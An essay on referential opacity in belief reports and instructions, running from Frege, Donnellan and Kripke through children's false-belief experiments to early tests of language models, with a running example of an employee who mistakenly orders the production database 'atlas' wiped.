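Descriptions cause less trouble for Russellians than names do. "The production database" contributes a condition rather than a particular machine to the proposition, so Russellians can accept the usual verdict that Dana does not believe, de dicto, that the production database is retired. The dispute over substitution is therefore mainly about names, and it affects how to score a model that answers "Yes, Dana believes that titan is retired, though she would not put it that way". This is Salmon's answer, and marking it as a failure to understand opacity assumes that Salmon is wrong. A bare "yes", however, could also come from a model that has lost track of what Dana knows. Asking the model whether Dana would agree with the sentence "titan is retired" helps distinguish this mistake from Salmon's view, because the correct answer is no on every theory discussed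 here.

The table gives each theory's verdict on three reports about Dana. It omits Fodor's third reading, which arises with phrases like "a hat just like mine", because none of the reports contains such a phrase.

| Theory | "Dana believes that the production database is retired" (de dicto) | "Dana believes that titan is retired" | "Dana believes, of the production database, that it is retired" (de re) |
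|---|---|---|---|
| Hintikka's worlds, with rigid names | False in the three-world model, but true once her belief about titan empties B(w₀) and makes every such report true | True | True |
| Hintikka's worlds, with names that vary | False | False | True, if she can identify the machine |
| Kaplan | False | False | True, since "atlas" meets his conditions |
| Kripke | False | No verdict | True, if such reports make sense |
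| Crimmins and Perry | False | Usually false, but true in some conversations | True |
| Larson and Ludlow | False | False | True, with the description outside the belief clause |
| Salmon, Soames and Braun | False | True | True |
| **Does a fixed answer key take sides?** | No, if the question makes the de dicto reading clear | **Yes** | Hardly, if the question makes the de re reading clear |

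## What is asked for when an instruction rests on a mistake

Dana's beliefs about atlas matter to her colleagues because she acts on them and asks others to do the same. Wanting, intending and ordering are opaque too. With an order, unlike a belief, we have to say what would count as carrying it out, as well as whether a report of it is true.

A colleague wrote a ticket about boreas, reporting that the test machine had been retired, but Dana thought the ticket was about atlas. She wants the retired test machine wiped because the company has sold it, and it must leave the building with no data on it.

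### Wanting and intending

Quine's contrast between wanting a particular sloop and wanting any sloop at all can be written in the same way as his contrast about believing in spies. In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* he paraphrased "I want a sloop" as a wish to have one, which gives a formula for each reading, in that order:

- ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)
- I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

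Spanish can mark the difference with the mood of a verb. "Procuro un perro que habla" means that I am looking for a particular talking dog, and "Procuro un perro que hable" means that any talking dog would do. English has no such marking, so "Get me a server that has 64 gigabytes of memory" could be a request for one machine the speaker has seen or for any machine of that size.

Quine held that wishing and striving are opaque, so the upper formula has the same problem as the one about Ralph and the spy. He fixed it in the same way, by moving the thing wished for outside the opaque part. Dana wishes of atlas that it be wiped. Because atlas is the production database, she also wishes this of the production database, but she does not wish that the production database be wiped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is controversial to analyse every want as a want that something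 be so. That dispute hardly affects this example, because Dana does want something to be so, namely that atlas be wiped.

An action, unlike a want, takes place whatever anyone calls it. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a person can know what he is doing under one description and not under another. In a passage quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally. If Dana wiped atlas herself, that same action would wipe the production database. It would be intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second.

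Donald Davidson rejected much of Anscombe's account of action but, as Hunter, in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, observes, he kept this part. In an essay of 1963, Davidson described a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. The man has done one thing, which has four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it doesn't explain why he alerted the prowler. Davidson concluded that a reason explains an action only under a description, and that it has two parts:

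- a favourable attitude towards actions with a certain property
- a belief that this action, under that description, has the property

Dana wants to clear the retired test machine, and she believes that wiping atlas would do so. Atlas is in fact the production database, but she does not believe that wiping the production database would clear the test machine, so under that description she has no reason to act. Her aim is unobjectionable, and all the harm comes from her belief. When she gives an instruction such as "wipe atlas", she mentions neither the aim nor the belief.

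When Dana delegates the job, she and the assistant may describe it differently. An assistant who knows that atlas is the production database and wipes it on her order has knowingly wiped the production database, even though Dana didn't intend that. Dana's ignorance doesn't excuse the assistant, even if it excuses her.

### When the person knows that two things are equivalent

Because Dana is ignorant of a fact, she does not intend to wipe the production database. But Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that people can intend one thing without intending its equivalent even when they know that the two are equivalent. In one example, a dental patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. When he agrees to treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance but doesn't intend to lose them with a 50% chance, though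 he knows that one is true exactly when the other is. In another, a citizen knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies. She intends that her taxes be paid, but need not intend that they be spent on ceremonies.

Khaitovich and Özgün explain both cases by arguing that a person can intend only what she believes she controls. The patient controls the reduction in risk but not the risk that remains. The dental case is the better evidence because the tax equivalence holds only if the monarch keeps to custom, so a theorist could separate the two propositions by considering a world in which he doesn't.

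The formal target of the paper is a theory by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, which represents a person's decision problem as a division of the possible worlds into options. Someone who has to get to the railway station might divide them into worlds where she takes the bus, worlds where she takes the tram and worlds where she walks. Let Con be the set of worlds in which her intentions are carried out, Π her decision problem, ⟦φ⟧ the worlds where φ is true, and sm(φ) the subject matter of φ. Then she intends that φ if and only if:

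- Con ⊆ ⟦φ⟧, so φ is true in every world where her intentions are carried out
- sm(φ) ⊑ Π, so every distinction that φ draws between worlds is one that her decision problem draws too

The second condition excludes many foreseen side effects. Someone who gets a tooth filled may know that it will hurt without intending the pain, because she isn't deciding whether to be in pain. But the theory takes the subject matter of a simple sentence to be the division between worlds where it is true and those where it is false. Two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds therefore have the same subject matter, and the theory implies that anyone who intends one intends the other. Khaitovich and Özgün replace these divisions with finer topics, which can differ even when the sentences are true in the same worlds. Their examples involve equivalent propositions rather than two names for one thing,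 so they don't settle whether someone who intends to wipe atlas also intends to wipe titan, the same server under its old name.

They keep the principle that a person who intends each of two things intends both together, though they acknowledge that some philosophers dispute it. Dana intends to wipe atlas and also intends to keep the production database running. If the principle holds, she has a combined intention that is consistent as far as she can tell but that no action could fulfil. Obeying her instruction would frustrate her intention to keep the database running, which she saw no need to mention.

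### Donnellan's order

In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Keith Donnellan (1966) applies the problem to orders and distinguishes two uses of a phrase such as "the book on the table". A speaker who uses it attributively means whatever fits the description. A speaker who uses it referentially has a particular thing in mind and uses the description to help the hearer pick it out.

His example is the order "Bring me the book on the table". Suppose the speaker has a particular book in mind, but it is lying beside the table. The hearer can bring that book and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant. If it is, the hearer has fulfilled the order, although the description was false. Now suppose the speaker has no particular book in mind, but gives the same order after being told that there is a book on a prized antique table, where nobody should put anything. If the table is bare, nobody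 can obey the order, because no other book will do.

Donnellan concluded that the use of a description depends on what the speaker intends on the occasion, not on whether the speaker believes that some particular thing fits it. At the trial of Jones for Smith's murder, a speaker who is sure of Jones's guilt may still say "Smith's murderer is insane" about whoever did it, because the killing was so brutal. If the killer turns out to be somebody else who is insane, the speaker was right. Conversely, a visitor who thinks the man on the throne is a usurper can ask his followers whether "the king" is in his countinghouse, and refer to that man without believing that he is king. Donnellan found no ambiguity in the grammar or in the meanings of the words, though he admitted that he had only intuitions to support this. If he is right, a hearer who has only the text of an instruction cannot tell which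 use the speaker intended.

A speaker who uses a description referentially can get a good deal wrong and still refer to something. Donnellan imagines asking whether "the man carrying a walking stick" in the distance is the professor of history. If the man is actually carrying an umbrella, the question is still about him. If the "man" is a rock, the speaker has referred to the rock, but the question has no sensible answer. Reference fails only if nothing is there, as with a trick of the light. The same holds when someone tells a technician to reboot the server with the red light. If the light is orange, the order is still about that server. If the object is a battery unit, the order has a definite target, but nobody can reboot it. If the speaker saw only a reflection, the order has no target.

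Donnellan also criticised P. F. Strawson's suggestion that when a speaker's description is wrong but the intended reference is clear, hearers amend the statement and judge the amended version. Strawson's example was a remark about "the United States Chamber of Deputies", a body that does not exist under that title. Donnellan replied that no single amendment is the right one. Hearers could substitute "the United States Congress" or "the lower house of the United States Congress", and the speaker might accept neither as a description of what he meant. Similarly, an assistant that changes Dana's "the retired test machine" to "the production database" may have found the machine she had in mind, but she would reject the new wording as a statement of what she asked for.

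### Kripke's reply

Donnellan thought his cases showed that Russell's theory of descriptions leaves out the referential use. Kripke answered in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977) that the cases may show something about speakers and nothing special about descriptions. He extended to reference the distinction between what words mean and what a speaker conveys by uttering them, as the University of Notre Dame's *Kripke on Donnellan* explains. Salmon and Soames also rely on this distinction.

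The semantic referent of a phrase is what the phrase picks out under the conventions of the language. The speaker's referent is the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent. In a simple case, the speaker intends to talk about whatever the phrase picks out. In a complex case, she has a particular thing in mind and believes that the phrase picks it out. If she is wrong, the two referents differ. Suppose she wants the book beside the table, mistakenly believes it is on the table, and tells someone to bring "the book on the table". On Kripke's account, a hearer who brings the book beside the table does what she wanted, but not what she literally asked for.

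Two of Kripke's arguments support this diagnosis. The first is that names behave in the same way. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, although the speakers are talking about Smith, and nobody would infer that the name has a second meaning. The second argument concerns an imaginary community whose language works exactly as Russell described. Its speakers would sometimes misdescribe things too, so Donnellan's cases would arise among them and can't show that English differs from their language. Kripke called his conclusions methodological and did not claim to have shown that Russell's theory is true of English.

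Someone carrying out an order may not need to decide which of the two philosophers is right. The hearer has two candidate objects and must find out whether they are the same, whether the order has two uses or its words and its speaker have different referents. Computer scientists shared this interest by the 1980s. Kronfeld (1988), in *Donnellan’s Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model*, analysed the cognitive structures behind the two uses as a first step towards a computational model of referring.

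### Three kinds of mistaken instruction

Misdescription is only one way for an instruction to go wrong. The table compares the original case with two variations on it.

| Kind of mistake | Dana's situation | What she would probably ask for if she knew the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity error: a false belief about which thing is which | She takes atlas for the retired test machine | Wipe boreas and leave atlas alone |
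| Property error: a false belief about what a correctly identified thing is like | She knows that atlas is the production database, which is due for replacement, and wrongly believes that it is fully backed up | Wipe atlas after a backup |
| Missing information: she lacks a relevant fact | She rightly believes that boreas is the retired test machine, but has not heard that it holds the only copy of a colleague's report | Copy the report, then wipe boreas |

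Redescribing Dana's identity error as a property error, by saying that she wrongly attributes to atlas the property of being the retired test machine, would leave out boreas, the source of the information in the ticket. In an identity error, the speaker has typically attached what she knows about one thing to another, and the remedy is to redirect the instruction. In the property error, atlas is the right machine throughout, and the assistant needs to wipe it at a different time.

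Dana's identity error has two parts. She mistakes atlas for the test machine that the ticket described, and she also thinks that atlas and the production database are separate machines. An assistant could correct the first mistake by telling her that boreas is the retired machine, but she might still not know that atlas is the production database.

Identity errors and property errors both produce a belief–reality mismatch, where a request rests on a belief that doesn't fit the actual state of the task. Missing information need not involve a false belief, since Dana may never have thought about her colleague's report. Opacity still matters, because although she wants that machine wiped, it would be misleading to say that she wants the machine with the only copy of the report wiped. An instruction can also lack information that its author has. If the company had two test machines and Dana wrote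 only "wipe the test machine", she might still know which one she meant.

### "Wipe atlas" and "wipe the retired test machine"

In the original case, the identity error, Dana could use either wording, and she thinks they are equivalent. Her underlying goal is for the machine that was sold to be empty when it leaves the building.

| Instruction and reading | What counts as compliance | Effect on the underlying goal |
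|---|---|---|
| "Wipe atlas", with the name used for the machine that bears it | Wiping atlas | Fails, and destroys the production database |
| "Wipe atlas", said while Dana looks at boreas and misreads its label | By the words, wiping atlas; by what Dana means, wiping boreas | Only wiping boreas achieves it |
| "Wipe the retired test machine", used attributively | Wiping boreas | Achieves it |
| "Wipe the retired test machine", used referentially for atlas | For Donnellan, wiping atlas; for Kripke, the words ask for boreas and Dana means atlas | Only wiping boreas achieves it |

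In Donnellan's example of the book, the hearer is right to ignore the false description and bring the thing the speaker had in mind. Doing the same with Dana's referential use of "the retired test machine" would destroy the company's data, because she correctly describes what she needs wiped but is mistaken about which machine fits the description. Always following the exact words is no safer, because it gives the right result for "wipe the retired test machine" but the wrong one for "wipe atlas".

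It may be unclear which machine Dana has in mind. She has logged in to atlas many times, but she is acting on a ticket about boreas. If she has atlas's login page open as she writes, we would naturally say she means atlas. If she is going by the ticket alone, perhaps she means whichever machine the ticket describes. She has never had to choose, because she thinks there is only one machine.

Dana's goal makes it clearer which machine should be wiped. Anyone who knew both machines and why she wanted one of them wiped could see that it is boreas. But that doesn't mean Dana has ordered boreas to be wiped. "Wipe atlas" doesn't refer to boreas, and an assistant that wiped boreas in response would be acting on its own view of her interests. Whether it should do so or ask her first depends on more than the meaning of her words.

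With the property error, the choice of reading makes no difference. Dana knows which machine atlas is and that it is the production database, so both terms refer to the machine she means. An assistant could correctly identify that machine and still lose the data if it didn't notice that she was wrong about the backup.

### Agreeing on a reference and repairing a plan

*Collaborating on Referring Expressions* (Heeman and Hirst, 1995), a paper on dialogue systems, presents a computational model of how a hearer might discover such mistakes. The model is based on experiments by Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs, in which one person described abstract tangram figures that were hard to put into words and a partner had to identify them. The partner accepted each description, rejected it or postponed a decision. If the partner didn't accept it, either person could repair, expand or replace it,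 and they continued until the description was good enough for their purpose. In one exchange, the describer spoke of a person who seemed to be carrying something that stuck out to the left. The partner asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left again, and the describer agreed.

Heeman and Hirst treated a referring phrase as a plan to get the hearer to identify an object. Each descriptive word is a step with conditions, one of which is that speaker and hearer mutually believe the object has the property described. This means roughly that both believe it and each knows that the other does. Together, the steps must also narrow the candidates to one. If a condition fails, the hearer locates the error at that step, and the two can then repair the phrase.

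Suppose Dana tells an assistant of this kind to wipe the retired test machine. She believes atlas fits the description, and the assistant believes boreas does. There is no machine they mutually believe to fit, so the condition fails and the assistant has grounds to ask which one she means. A simpler assistant that used only its own records would find exactly one retired test machine and wipe boreas. That would seem to achieve Dana's goal, but she would still think the company had sold atlas, and she might send the production database out of the building.

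"Wipe atlas" is harder for the model. Dana and the assistant both know which machine has that name, so the reference succeeds at once and neither has any reason to refashion it. Her mistake is in the larger plan, outside the phrase the model covers. Heeman and Hirst deliberately studied referring phrases apart from the larger requests that contain them. Their program also did not use detected errors to revise the hearer's beliefs.

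Martha Pollack had already analysed mistakes in the larger plan, in work published in 1986 and 1990. Earlier programs inferred a user's plan on the assumption that the user's beliefs about which actions produce which results matched those built into the program. Pollack dropped this assumption and treated a plan as a set of beliefs and intentions. The planner intends certain actions, and believes that she can perform them and that they will achieve her goal. As Heeman and Hirst summarise it, a plan must be coherent but need not be valid. It is coherent if the planner believes that each action contributes to the goal, even if some of the conditions for the plan's success do not hold.

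In Pollack's main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to make the file readable only by faculty. Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't restrict system managers. A program that answered only the question would leave the user with a false sense of security. A program that assumed the user knew this about system managers could not explain why the user would ask. A helpful answer gives the command and warns that it will not keep Tom out. To produce that answer, the program has to attribute to the user a belief that the program does not share.

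On this analysis, Dana's plan is coherent but invalid. She intends to wipe atlas, believes that this will clear the machine the company has sold, and wants that machine empty before it leaves the building. An assistant that assumed she shared its beliefs would have to suppose that she wanted to destroy the production database, or give up looking for a sensible purpose. To reconstruct her actual plan, an assistant must attribute to her the false belief that atlas is the retired test machine. It must record that belief under the name "atlas", because the plan would make no sense under the description "the production database".

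## How children and adults handle descriptions a believer does not share

Pollack's program had to reconstruct a user's plan from beliefs that it did not share. People do this for one another every day, so they are the natural standard for a program, but their performance is uneven. Many five-year-olds know that a character has not learned that two descriptions refer to the same thing, yet they predict his behaviour as if he had, much like a program that keeps one record per machine. Adults do better, but they disagree about whether some belief reports are true.

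### The stolen watch and the die that was an eraser

In the usual test of whether children understand false beliefs, a boy called Maxi puts away his chocolate and leaves. Someone moves it while he is gone, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds tend to point to the chocolate's new location, and most children start to answer correctly at age four. A child who passes has distinguished Maxi's belief from the facts. But Maxi and the child both think of the object as "the chocolate", so the child doesn't have to consider which description Maxi would use.

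In 1987 the psychologist James Russell published a test of whether children attribute to a believer a description he does not share. Apperly's doctoral thesis, *Children's mental representation of referential relations* (1998), summarises the method and results. Children aged five to seven heard a story in which a man with curly red hair steals George's watch, but George never sees him. The children had to judge whether "we can say" that George was telling himself to look for someone with curly red hair. The correct answer is no. On questions like this, five-year-olds were wrong 87.5% of the time and seven-year-olds about half the time, though nearly all the children knew that George did not know the colour of the thief's hair.

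Russell's questions had up to four nested clauses and asked about what "we can say" as well as about George. Apperly simplified them. Children aged four and five handled a die and learned that it was also an eraser, then watched a puppet called Heinz look at it in its box without touching it. Of the five-year-olds asked "Does Heinz know the die is an eraser?", 67% correctly said no. In a separate group asked "Does Heinz know there's an eraser in the box?", only 14% did. With a ball that was secretly a present for Heinz, the figures were 71% and 18%.

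The second question has a de re reading, however. It can mean "Does Heinz know about the thing in the box, which is in fact an eraser?", and the answer to that is yes. The first question gets a no on either reading. So the children may have understood Heinz perfectly well and heard the second question in a way that the experimenter did not intend. To rule this out, Apperly asked 130 children aged four to six to predict what Heinz would do:

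- The child looks at the die in its box, then feels it and learns that it is also an eraser.
- The child sees an ordinary eraser in a second box.
- Heinz looks into both boxes but does not touch anything.
- The experimenter closes the boxes and shows the child a face drawn in pencil. Heinz wants to change its frown to a smile, so he needs an eraser.
- The child answers two questions, in either order: "Where will Heinz go to find an eraser?" and "Does Heinz know that the die is an eraser?"

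Heinz has seen only one thing he would call an eraser, so he should go to the ordinary one. The same children took a false-belief test. They found a toy horse inside a box with a teddy on the outside and had to say what Heinz would expect to find in the box.

| Age | Passed the false-belief test | Said that Heinz did not know the die was an eraser | Sent Heinz to the ordinary eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
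| 4 (39 children) | 49% | 41% | 38% |
| 5 (54 children) | 87% | 81% | 50% |
| 6 (37 children) | 92% | 100% | 65% |

Pointing at random would give 50% in the last column. The children did slightly worse with a ball that contained a hidden bell, where the figures were 38%, 41% and 54%. Asking the children about Heinz's knowledge first made no significant difference to where they sent him, so they had not simply forgotten what he didn't know.

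In a control task, the child hid one of two identical pencil sharpeners while Heinz was away. When asked where Heinz would look for a sharpener, 87% of the five-year-olds chose the one he knew about. They could allow for Heinz not having seen an object, but had trouble when he had seen it and knew it under only one description. In an article on these experiments, *Children's mental representation of referential relations* (1998), Apperly and Robinson argued that children can pass false-belief tests with a more basic ability than theories at the time assumed.

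### A simpler task and the reply to it

Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed*, suspected that the eraser task was hard for reasons unrelated to descriptions. The child has to remember two objects, and "an eraser" fits both. Their version has one object, a soft toy bunny that becomes a carrot when turned inside out. A puppet called Susi sees the bunny go into box 1 and leaves. While she is away, the experimenter turns it into a carrot and puts it back. Susi returns and sees the carrot go from box 1 to box 2. The child is then asked where Susi will look for her bunny. She should look in box 1, because she doesn't know that the carrot is the bunny.

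Of the 20 four- and five-year-olds given this task, 14 answered correctly on their first trial, and 15 passed an ordinary false-belief test. The two results had a correlation of 0.51. Children might have thought of the toy as a bunny with a carrot hidden inside it, so Rakoczy and colleagues tested 26 children with less ambiguous objects, such as a pen that was also a rattle. Correlations with the false-belief test were about 0.8, even after allowing for age and vocabulary. The researchers concluded that children come to understand false beliefs and descriptions together, at four or five.

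Perner, Huemer and Leahy (2015), in *Mental files and belief*, replied by changing the same task slightly so that Susi stays and learns that the ball is also a rattle. The experimenter then hides the object in his hands, shakes it, says that he has a rattle and moves it to box 2. Susi can therefore work out that the ball is in box 2. The key group was 24 children who passed the false-belief test but failed a harder one about what somebody thinks she knows. When Susi did not know that the ball was the rattle, at least 80% of their answers were right. When she did know, only 20% were right, and most of the children predicted that she would go to the empty box. In a smaller replication, the figures were 81% and 24%.

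These children may therefore have passed the original task without considering whether Susi knew that the two names referred to the same object. Perner and colleagues suggest that a child of this age opens a separate mental file for each noun and joins her own files for the ball and the rattle, but never joins the files she keeps for Susi's beliefs. The child then never adds information about the rattle to Susi's file for the ball. A program with separate entries for Dana's beliefs about "atlas" and "the production database" would have the same fault if it didn't connect the entries after somebody told her that both names referred to the same machine. It would predict her behaviour correctly only while she didn't know this.

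The earlier study contains a hint of the same pattern. In one of its control conditions, Susi watched the toy change, so she knew that the bunny was the carrot. Of the ten children in that condition who passed the false-belief test, five wrongly sent her to box 1 on their first trial with such a toy, compared with two of the ten who failed the test. The numbers are small, and Rakoczy and colleagues used this condition only to check that children did not always answer "box 1".

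Huemer, Perner and Leahy (2017), in *Mental files theory of mind*, then tested 129 children on versions of the task with two erasers. Among those who passed the false-belief test but failed the harder one, 47% of answers were correct when Heinz saw the die after the child learned that it was an eraser, as in the original experiment. When he saw it before the child learned this, or only heard where it was, at least 73% were correct. "An eraser" was ambiguous in every version, as "a sharpener" had been in Apperly's control task, so ambiguity alone cannot explain the original failures. Apperly and Robinson's account doesn't predict the difference either, because Heinz's knowledge was equally partial in every version.

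One weakness of the reply is that children who pass false-belief tests often start to fail questions about characters whose beliefs are true, even when the object has only one name. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür ran seven experiments in *Why Do Young Children Look so Smart and Older Children Look so Dumb* and found that this difficulty disappeared after they made some changes to how the task was presented as a conversation. Researchers from both camps worked together on Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues' *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks ...* and also traced the problem to confusing questions. Perhaps a question with too obvious an answer also puzzled the children in the rattle study. But a general confusion about true beliefs would not explain why they had no trouble when the experimenter called the object "a thing that rattles" instead of "a rattle", since Susi's belief was true in both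 versions.

### What passing a false-belief test is evidence of

The two sides still disagree about the age at which children overcome this difficulty. *A Mental Files Theory of Mind* (2023) puts it at about six, when children master the harder belief tests. If that is right, children can pass false-belief tests for two years before they reliably handle descriptions the believer does not share, so passing those tests is poor evidence that they can.

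If Rakoczy and colleagues are right instead, a false-belief test is a fair, though indirect, sign that a four-year-old can handle descriptions, because the two abilities develop together in children. That would not show that one ability requires the other. In *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind tasks*, Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy found that 84 children aged three to six performed equally well on matched tasks whether or not descriptions mattered. But 81 two-year-olds, tested through their behaviour in a game-like interaction instead of through explicit questions, succeeded only on the tasks where descriptions did not matter.

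Researchers have also given false-belief tests to language models. Models do not develop as children do, so a correlation among German kindergarten children gives little reason to expect that a model that passes these tests will also be sensitive to descriptions. Testing for that sensitivity requires an item in which the believer does not know that one of the descriptions fits the object. The rattle study shows that it also requires a matching item in which the believer has learned that both descriptions fit, since a model that always assumed the believer did not connect them would pass the first item and fail the second.

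### Adults and the poetry competition

The linguists Zhang and Davidson, in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, asked American adults to rate belief reports after reading short stories. In one story, Julie is judging a poetry competition and thinks that a poem about the ocean will win. She has concluded that Nicole wrote it, but its author is Elizabeth. Participants then rated one of two sentences on a five-point scale from "highly disagree" to "highly agree":

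- "Julie believes that Nicole's poem will win the competition", which describes the poem as Julie thinks of it (de dicto)
- "Julie believes that Elizabeth's poem will win the competition", which describes it as it is (de re)

Semantic theories generally predict that both de dicto and de re sentences have a true reading. Zhang and Davidson analysed answers from 51 participants, who each saw two sentences of each type across four stories. More than half chose "highly agree" for both de dicto sentences, and nobody chose "highly disagree" for either. "Highly agree" was also the most common answer for the de re sentences, but about a quarter of their ratings were "highly disagree". Fifteen people fully accepted both de re sentences and five fully rejected both. The difference between de dicto and de re ratings was clear in only two of the four stories.

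People do not resist all de re readings, though. In a second experiment, with 60 participants in the analysis, some read a story in which Julie admires an anonymous poem and does not know who wrote it. More than half of their ratings of "Julie believes that Elizabeth's poem will win the competition" were "highly agree". Other participants read the same sentence after a story in which Julie is sure that Elizabeth's entry will win, whichever poem it is, which made the de dicto reading true. Over three quarters of their ratings were "highly agree", but the difference between the two stories was not statistically reliable.

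A third experiment compared the two kinds of de re story, with the same sentence to rate and 54 participants in the analysis. One person fully rejected both sentences when Julie merely didn't know the author, and nine did when she had the wrong author in mind. Zhang and Davidson tentatively suggest that the mistake supplies a competing phrase, "Nicole's poem", and that a sentence starting "Julie believes that" leads readers to expect Julie's own way of describing things. They did not measure how people process the sentences. A low rating also doesn't show that someone cannot get the de re reading, since a person who took the sentence de dicto would be right to reject it.

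Adults who read Dana's story would probably disagree about whether to accept the report "Dana believes that the production database is retired", because she has made an identity error about atlas. If she had simply never heard what atlas was for, most of them might accept it.

### Why a test needs answers from people

Adults do not always accept a de re report, even when the believer simply does not know that the description applies. Apperly asked 33 students aged 17 and 18 the questions about Heinz, who had seen the ball but did not know that it was a present, much as Julie did not know that Elizabeth had written the poem. Thirty of the students said that Heinz did not know there was a present in the box, so they took the question de dicto. Most of Zhang and Davidson's participants, by contrast, accepted the de re report about Julie. The studies differ in ways that could matter, including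 the verb ("know" or "believe"), the form of the answer and the emphasis on keeping the present secret from Heinz.

No theory of belief reports predicts this pattern by itself, because a theory can predict that a sentence has two readings but not how many people will choose each one after a particular story. Test designers can't safely guess these numbers either. On the item with the die, only 25 of the 33 students gave the expected answer, and Apperly had anticipated that some would think anyone could tell by looking that the die was also an eraser. A model that gave the unexpected answer might have made the same assumption about the object and still have understood what Heinz knew.

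A fair test of a model therefore needs adults to answer the same questions about the same stories, in the same words, with results reported for each item. If nearly all the adults agree, a model that answers differently is probably wrong. If they split, as they did over Elizabeth's poem, marking one answer as correct would penalise the model for a reading that many people share. Questions about action are safer, because Heinz will go to only one box for his eraser. But the children's results show that answers to even these questions can depend on when he saw the die, or on whether the experimenter said "rattle" or "thing that rattles".

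## The first tests of opacity in language models

Researchers tested language models for opacity several times between 2022 and 2024, but none of the tests described here compared a model's answers with people's answers to the same items. The models are now outdated, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The designs still matter because a model could pass or fail most of the tests for reasons unrelated to what the believer knows.

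A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing words from the text around them. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it, while BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks in the middle of a passage.

### Languages in which context changes nothing

The work on opacity in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) grew out of a dispute about whether a program can learn meaning from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that it cannot. They said a learner that read all the Java code on GitHub, but never saw any of it run, would not learn what the code does. They conceded that unit tests, which state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input, might give the learner some access to meaning. In 2021 William Merrill and three colleagues proved that for one class of languages,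 statements of this kind are enough in principle. From statements that two expressions have the same meaning, a learner can build representations that let it tell whether any other two expressions do.

The languages in that class are strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same meaning wherever it can occur. Let ⟦e⟧ be the meaning of an expression e standing alone, and ⟦e | l, r⟧ its meaning with the text l on its left and r on its right. Then ⟦e | l, r⟧ = ⟦e⟧ for every expression e and every context in which e makes sense. Ordinary arithmetic is strongly transparent, since "(3 + 5)" stands for eight in any formula. English is not, if only because what "I" and "here" refer to depends on the speaker and the place.

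Wu and colleagues proved that opacity also prevents a language from being strongly transparent. In their notation, a context (l, r) is opaque if ⟦a⟧ = ⟦b⟧ but ⟦l a r⟧ ≠ ⟦l b r⟧ for some terms a and b. For Dana, l is "Dana believes that", r is "is retired", a is "atlas" and b is "the production database". The proof assumes that the language is compositional, so that some function f gives the meaning of a whole sentence from the meanings its parts have in their places. Now suppose that a language with such a context were strongly transparent:

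1. ⟦l a r⟧ = f(⟦l⟧, ⟦a⟧, ⟦r⟧), because each part means in its place what it means alone.
2. f(⟦l⟧, ⟦a⟧, ⟦r⟧) = f(⟦l⟧, ⟦b⟧, ⟦r⟧), because a and b have the same meaning.
3. f(⟦l⟧, ⟦b⟧, ⟦r⟧) = ⟦l b r⟧, for the same reason as in step 1.

So ⟦l a r⟧ = ⟦l b r⟧, which contradicts the assumption that the context is opaque. Frege denies strong transparency when he claims that a name changes its reference inside a belief clause.

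The proof needs ⟦atlas⟧ and ⟦the production database⟧ to be equal, and they are equal only if the meaning of a term is the thing it picks out. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead give the terms different intensions from the start, in which case the proof would not apply. They follow a standard textbook in which words contribute their extensions by default and a verb such as "believes" triggers a switch to intensions. The theorem also doesn't show that a language model cannot learn English. The 2021 result guarantees only that strongly transparent languages are learnable, and some other languages are certainly learnable too. For example, a learner could memorise a small enough language, however much its words depended on context.

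### Probing an artificial logic

To find out how much context-dependence matters in practice, Wu and colleagues trained models from scratch on a toy language. Its sentences combine T (true) and F (false) with signs for "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). The training text was 819 million equations between sentences with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). No equation had T or F alone on either side, so the text never directly included the value of a sentence.

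They examined the models with probes. As a model processes a sentence, it represents each word at each layer as a vector, a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from those vectors, while leaving the model unchanged. Here the probe received vectors for two sentences and predicted whether the sentences had the same value. If it predicts this correctly for sentences outside its training data, the vectors contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

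A probe might also learn the task by itself, without relying on anything the model had learned. Wu and colleagues checked for this by training the same kind of probe on models with random weights, where it scored about 50%, no better than guessing. On the trained model built like GPT-2, it scored 98.8%. The score fell to chance for a model trained on text without equations of the form a = a, so that model had apparently not learned what the equals sign meant.

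The researchers then changed the meanings of the sentences while keeping the grammar. In the altered logic, (¬T) turns every T in the expression it is joined to into F, and (¬F) turns every F into T. For example, ((¬T) ∨ (T ∧ T)) is true in ordinary logic because its right-hand side is true, but it is false in the altered logic because the (¬T) on the left turns both Ts on the right into F. The table gives accuracy for the simplest probe and for a direct test, in which the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to T and F as the value of a sentence.

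| Model and method | Transparent logic | Altered logic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2-style, direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa-style, probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa-style, direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

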